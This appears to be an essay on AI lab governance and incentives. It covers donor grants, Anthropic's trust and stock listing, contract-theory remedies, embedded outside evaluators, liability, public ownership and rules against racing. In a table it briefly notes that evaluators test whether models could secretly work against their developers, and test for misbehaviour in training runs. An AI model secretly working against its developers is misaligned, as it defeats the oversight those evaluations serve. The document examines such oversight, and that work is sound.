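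It is also unclear how hard the trustees would push. According to Anthropic, its board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors in consultation with the company. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large stockholders can sue the trustees, but according to the Harvard chapter, either is unlikely to sue a trustee for allowing something unsafe and profitable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing as describing a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, do not come from AI safety research.

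### Influence, or help for a racing lab?

People who worry about the same risks disagree about whether to fund labs at all. Supporters of the OpenAI grant think someone will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful person involved in the lab's decisions. Critics think money from safety-focused donors helps a lab race, either by paying for research or by making the lab look responsible.

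Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, made the second charge soon after the grant. He argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. The commenter in the forum thread remembers it differently, saying Altman was happy to offer the seat but wouldn't have minded a refusal.

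Participants in the thread also argue about whether the $30 million grant sped OpenAI up. One compares research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, with a 1% chance that any ball is a breakthrough. The grant would pay for 30 draws, which would give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough. For a lab that could already afford 100 draws, the grant would raise the chance from 63% to 73%. OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, and if OpenAI could have had access to all of that money, the grant would have made almost no difference.

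The commenter who had reviewed the correspondence thinks OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner without the grant. If so, the money may even have delayed the commercial turn a little. But this defence also implies that Karnofsky's influence depended mostly on persuasion, because a lab that could easily have done without the money had little reason to change its plans to keep it.

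The same dispute arose over Anthropic. One person invited to invest at a valuation of about $1 billion later said they had declined because they didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea. Others replied that a small investment changes nothing and that an investor can publicly refuse to endorse the company. The objection to the second point is that very few investors did so.

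Different evidence bears on influence, money and credibility:

| Where to look | Evidence that the donor helped | Evidence that the donor did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Board records | The lab accepted a costly delay after the donor's director objected | The director's presence helped the lab to deflect criticism |
| The lab's finances at the time | Other funders would have replaced the money at once | The lab would have had to cut back capability research |
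| Hiring | People moved from capability work to safety work | People left safety work elsewhere to speed up the lab |

A single grant might both bring a model forward by a month and lead the lab to test that model for longer. A donor would need to know the size of each effect to decide whether the grant was worth making, but labs and their funders keep most of the relevant records private.

### What donors' money can buy now

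A grant the size of Open Philanthropy's $30 million would not get a donor the same position today. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion, about 3,600 times that amount, from its listing and an accompanying private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the grant would equal about four hours of sales. He estimates the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, while The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts them at about $900 billion.

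Suppose a longer round of tests cost Anthropic a tenth of one quarter's revenue. Compensating the company would take about $1.7 billion, or 56 grants the size of the one to OpenAI. If a lab and its investors would lose more from a slower plan than a donor has to spend, that donor cannot cover the loss alone, however much it values the plan.

Donors with little money therefore have more to gain from paying for evaluators, or for work that changes what governments and boards do. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's filing commits it to accepting embedded outside evaluators, but doesn't commit it to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does. This gives donors an opportunity to fund good evaluators, though other people would still need to act on the findings.

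The next large donors may come from the labs. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% of the stock would be worth $75 billion. The founders each hold more than $20 billion in shares, so their pledges come to at least $112 billion. The pledges don't guarantee that the money will go to AI safety.

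These donors could afford to compete with investors, but while they hold Anthropic shares, they lose money when the company slows down. If a slower plan cut the share price by 10%, a fund holding $75 billion of shares would lose $7.5 billion. The fund could avoid that loss by selling its shares before asking Anthropic to slow down, but it would give up any votes attached to them.

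## Which contracts and rules would bring the outcome closer to efficient?

A donor who can't outbid a lab's investors might do better to change the rules they all compete under. The right change depends on the problem. For example, fining labs for moving fast won't let a funder see their safety work, and an audit won't stop two labs from racing.

### Paying the funders instead of the lab

When funders can't see the lab's effort, each gains by insuring the lab against the others' incentives. Bernheim and Whinston suggest two remedies besides cooperation among the funders. The first is a "principals' principal", a risk-neutral party that never deals with the lab. For each outcome, it pays each funder what that outcome is worth to the other funders, minus what those others pay the lab. A funder then gains or loses as much from a change in the lab's behaviour as the whole group does.

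In the earlier example of five funders, suppose careful safety work is worth an extra 30 to the group. Separately they get careless work, because a funder who insures the lab saves 8.65 in payments and loses only 6 in benefits. Careful work raises the chance of a year without a serious incident from 50% to 90%, so a good year must be worth 75 more than a bad one, or 15 more to each funder. The principals' principal could offer each funder this contract:

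- After a good year, it pays the funder 35.8. This is the 60 that the good year is worth to the other four, minus the 24.2 they pay the lab.
- After a bad year, it collects 0.2, which is what the other four pay the lab.
- In return, the funder pays a fixed fee of 32.2, so the principals' principal breaks even on average if the lab is careful.

A funder who insured the lab would still save 8.65, but would now lose 14.4 from this contract in addition to the 6. Its net loss of 11.75 would equal the group's loss, so the funder does not change the lab's incentives.

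Under the contracts, the principals' principal loses 18 after a good year and gains 162 after a bad one. If it could deal with the lab, it would gain much by getting the lab to be careless, so Bernheim and Whinston insist that the two not deal with each other. They show that payments among principals who can all deal with the agent don't change the outcome, because each principal can undo them in its own offer to the agent.

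Their second remedy is an intermediary that also doesn't mind risk. The funders make their offers to the intermediary, and only the intermediary pays the lab. Suppose each funder promises it 15 after a good year in return for a fixed fee. Careful work then brings the intermediary an extra 30 on average and costs it an extra 18.25, so the intermediary pays the lab to work carefully. Because the intermediary has no use for insurance, no funder can profit by insuring it.

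This arrangement fails if a funder can make its own deal with the lab. The funder could insure the lab against the intermediary's incentives and collect 6.25 on average. The lab would become careless, but the funder would lose nothing because it had already promised its whole benefit to the intermediary.

A government could act as a principals' principal by giving a lab's investors a tax credit after each year without a serious incident. But it would have to stop buying from the lab and regulating it, which few governments would accept. The nearest thing to an intermediary would be a holding company through which all outside money passed. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) mentions a listed holding company that would own a large part of a lab, though as a way to let more people invest. Even with a holding company, a cloud company would have to talk to the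 lab about chips, and could reward it with an early delivery that no outsider would recognise as a payment. Requiring labs to disclose all their contracts with their backers would reveal some of these side deals, but not unwritten favours.

### Getting offers for every plan

In the bad equilibrium of the three-plan example, the lab takes the fast plan because the investor and the donor each bid only on their favourite. Asking every backer to name a sum for every plan on a standard term sheet might be enough to fix this, since filling in the other lines costs a backer nothing. But backers could still decline to offer serious sums, and one who expects zeros from the others may well write zero too. The lab also shouldn't draw up the list of plans, since it earns more when its backers overlook the compromise.

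The two backers could instead pool their money in a fund that negotiates for both. If the fund paid the lab 1 for the balanced plan, the backers would keep 12 between them, compared with 3 in the bad equilibrium and 9 in the truthful one. They would have to agree on how to divide the 12. They would also have to give up making separate offers, because otherwise the investor could still buy the fast plan on its own.

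Competition law may also keep the principals from cooperating. Bernheim and Whinston note that the law forbids explicit cooperation when the principals are firms in the same industry. Two cloud companies that jointly set terms for a lab could easily look like a buyers' cartel, even if they said their purpose was safety.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators make it easier for funders to reward safety work, and they can also embarrass a lab. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the sample size and framing of a survey about the model's use.

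Until recently, evaluators mostly worked from outside the labs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes inviting experts to test models and check the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

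Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 15 six METR staff had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16.

| Evaluator and lab | Task | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to the lab's own risk staff, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
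| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Records and checkpoints from that run | Terms not reported |
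| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers placed in the company | Some findings; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This gap is serious because a donor or regulator would most want to pay for conduct, and these projects mostly examine models.

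The right to publish matters as much as access, since funders can reward only what they learn about. If a lab must approve a report before publication and no report appears, its backers should suspect bad news, but only if they know an evaluation took place. METR's terms at Anthropic are better because METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

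Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. Before it signed these agreements, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) or wrote publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, their former colleagues may now tell evaluators less.

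Another problem is who pays the evaluators. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group accepts no payment for its evaluations, though labs give it model access and free usage. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic also chose Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group. This arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators should not depend on it financially, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes.

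Suppose a firm earns $2 million for evaluating a lab and $50 million from other work with it. If a harsh report creates even a 5% chance of losing the other work, the expected loss is $2.5 million, more than the whole evaluation fee. The firm then has a reason to soften its report even if nobody offers a bribe. This is the same side-dealing problem that defeats the principals' principal. In an open letter, a group of evaluators asked for a similar separation, under which embedded evaluators would have no other significant business with the lab. Paying evaluators from a common fund, financed by labs or taxpayers and run by neither the labs nor their investors, would help.

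Even an honest evaluator may not learn enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said testing gets less accurate as researchers move from single models to systems of many agents. So I expect embedded evaluators to improve what funders know about incidents and company practices sooner than about the chance of a catastrophe.

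### Charging the lab for harm to outsiders

The public would still have no part in the bargain if information about the lab improved. In the three-plan example, the public loses 9 under the fast plan and 5 under the balanced one. A tax equal to these losses would lower the totals for the lab and its backers to 1 and 8. The paced plan would still be worth 10, so truthful offers would lead the lab to choose it. The tax has to be based on the risk the lab creates, so somebody must estimate that risk in advance.

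Liability doesn't require the estimate, because the lab pays only after harm occurs, but a lab can't pay more than it has. Suppose the losses of 9 and 5 come from a disaster that would cost the public 1,000, with a 0.9% chance under the fast plan and a 0.5% chance under the balanced one. If the lab can pay only 200, its expected liability is 1.8 under the fast plan and 1 under the balanced plan. The balanced plan is then worth 12 to the lab and its backers, and the lab keeps it. The lab would switch to the paced plan only if it could pay more than 600.

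Compulsory insurance would raise that limit, but no insurer could cover the worst cases that safety donors worry about, and some catastrophes might leave no court to order payment. Liability is therefore better suited to ordinary accidents, and taxes or direct limits to disasters that nobody could pay for.

### Letting the public own the labs

Another way to include the public is to make it a shareholder. In Bostrom's version, "open global investment", one or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares, which would usually carry votes. In his example, a single foreign country could hold perhaps 20%, and charities would own a significant portion. Each company would obey its host country's safety laws, and the host would promise not to seize it.

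Bostrom prefers this to a government project partly because property law already exists and powerful people would have a stake in defending it. He also thinks rival countries might race less hard against a company they partly owned. Shareholders might want more than profit, because the company's products could greatly change their own lives. In the three-plan example, a shareholder who might be hurt in a disaster has a reason to vote for the paced plan.

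How much this helps depends on who owns the shares. If the owners would suffer a tenth of the public's loss and counted it in full, the balanced plan would still be worth 12.5 to the lab's backers, against 10 for the paced plan. The paced plan would be worth more only if the owners bore more than 60% of the loss. Even then, a small shareholder may not bother to vote, for the same reason that one member of the public wouldn't bother to pay.

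Bostrom accepts that ownership would be very unequal, since the richest 1% own almost half the world's wealth, but he argues that a nationalised American project would be more unequal. On a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. This is a fair answer to those who want nationalisation for the sake of equality, but the people most exposed to AI risk could still have very few votes under either arrangement. He also notes that three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

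Rival countries might build their own AGI anyway, because the United States could refuse to export the most capable models to them. Bostrom grants this, and claims only that share ownership would make their projects somewhat less urgent. He takes no side on whether there should be one company or several. Several companies would keep racing unless they had mostly the same owners, while a single company would hold enormous power.

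His proposal also conflicts with the remedy of taxing risk. To reassure investors, the host government would promise not to impose special punitive taxes on the company. A tax on dangerous plans could look like one, so the promise would need an exception for it. The government would keep its power to stop an unsafe product or halt development, which may matter more if regulators use it.

### One rule for every lab

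In the two-lab example, each side gains 2 by going fast while its rival stays balanced, and gains 1 by going fast when its rival does too. A penalty on the fast plan changes the result as follows:

| Penalty on the fast plan | What the labs do | Total for both sides, before penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both go fast | 18 |
| Between 1 and 2 | One goes fast | 23 |
| Above 2 | Both stay balanced | 26 |

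A penalty above 2 makes the balanced plan the better choice for each lab whatever the other does, so neither lab pays it. If a regulator would catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to be above 8. Existing state and EU laws don't impose such a penalty, because they fine labs for breaking safety or reporting rules, not for speed.

One lab could slow down alone, without a rule, but its own side would fall from 9 to 8 while its rival's side would rise to 15. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

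The labs could also set a penalty themselves. For example, each could deposit money that it would lose if it broke an agreed limit on research speed. Both sides would gain 4 if both labs signed, so each could sign on the condition that the other did. Gan points out that joint standard-setting is judged case by case under American competition law, and suggests treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. Regulators would still have to watch for labs that used a safety agreement to keep prices high. A domestic agreement would also not cover foreign labs.

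Gan describes another way to end a race, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once so that none can get ahead. In practice, the labs would be tempted to hold some findings back, and foreign rivals could read the published ones too.

### The White House accord

American policy has taken a different course. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control:

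1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Gan concludes that the accord could reduce risk through safety work but won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before.

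The accord's supporters don't see that as a failure. According to CNBC, Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and doesn't want to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Reuters reports that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. The supporters have a point about Gan's common rule, which leaves out what customers gain from getting better models sooner. If those gains are large and the chance of catastrophe is small, a strict speed limit could do more harm than good.

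But this argument is about where to set a limit, and it gives less support for trusting each lab to set its own. If the danger is real, a lab that finds a fault under the accord still falls behind its rivals when it stops to fix the problem. The accord may have helped evaluators get into the labs, since OpenAI says its November agreements carry out its commitments under the accord. Altman had already made a stronger promise more than two weeks before the signing.

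### When a promise to pause depends on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it is for one lab to hold back alone. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised not to release a model that tests found too risky until it had adequate safeguards, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In October 2024 the company repeated that it would delay a release if a model came close to certain dangerous capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, warned in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without "hard constraints" companies could easily persuade themselves to cut safety work short to keep up with competitors.

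In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The change would make sense for either lab in the two-lab example, where slowing down alone always leaves a lab worse off.

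The new condition is weakest when the labs are level, which is when a pause would matter most. Two labs with the same policy would both keep going, because neither would have a significant lead. A promise to pause if the other lab does the same would work better. If both labs made that promise and could check each other's compliance, neither could get ahead by breaking it, and each side would choose between 13 from pausing together and 9 from racing.
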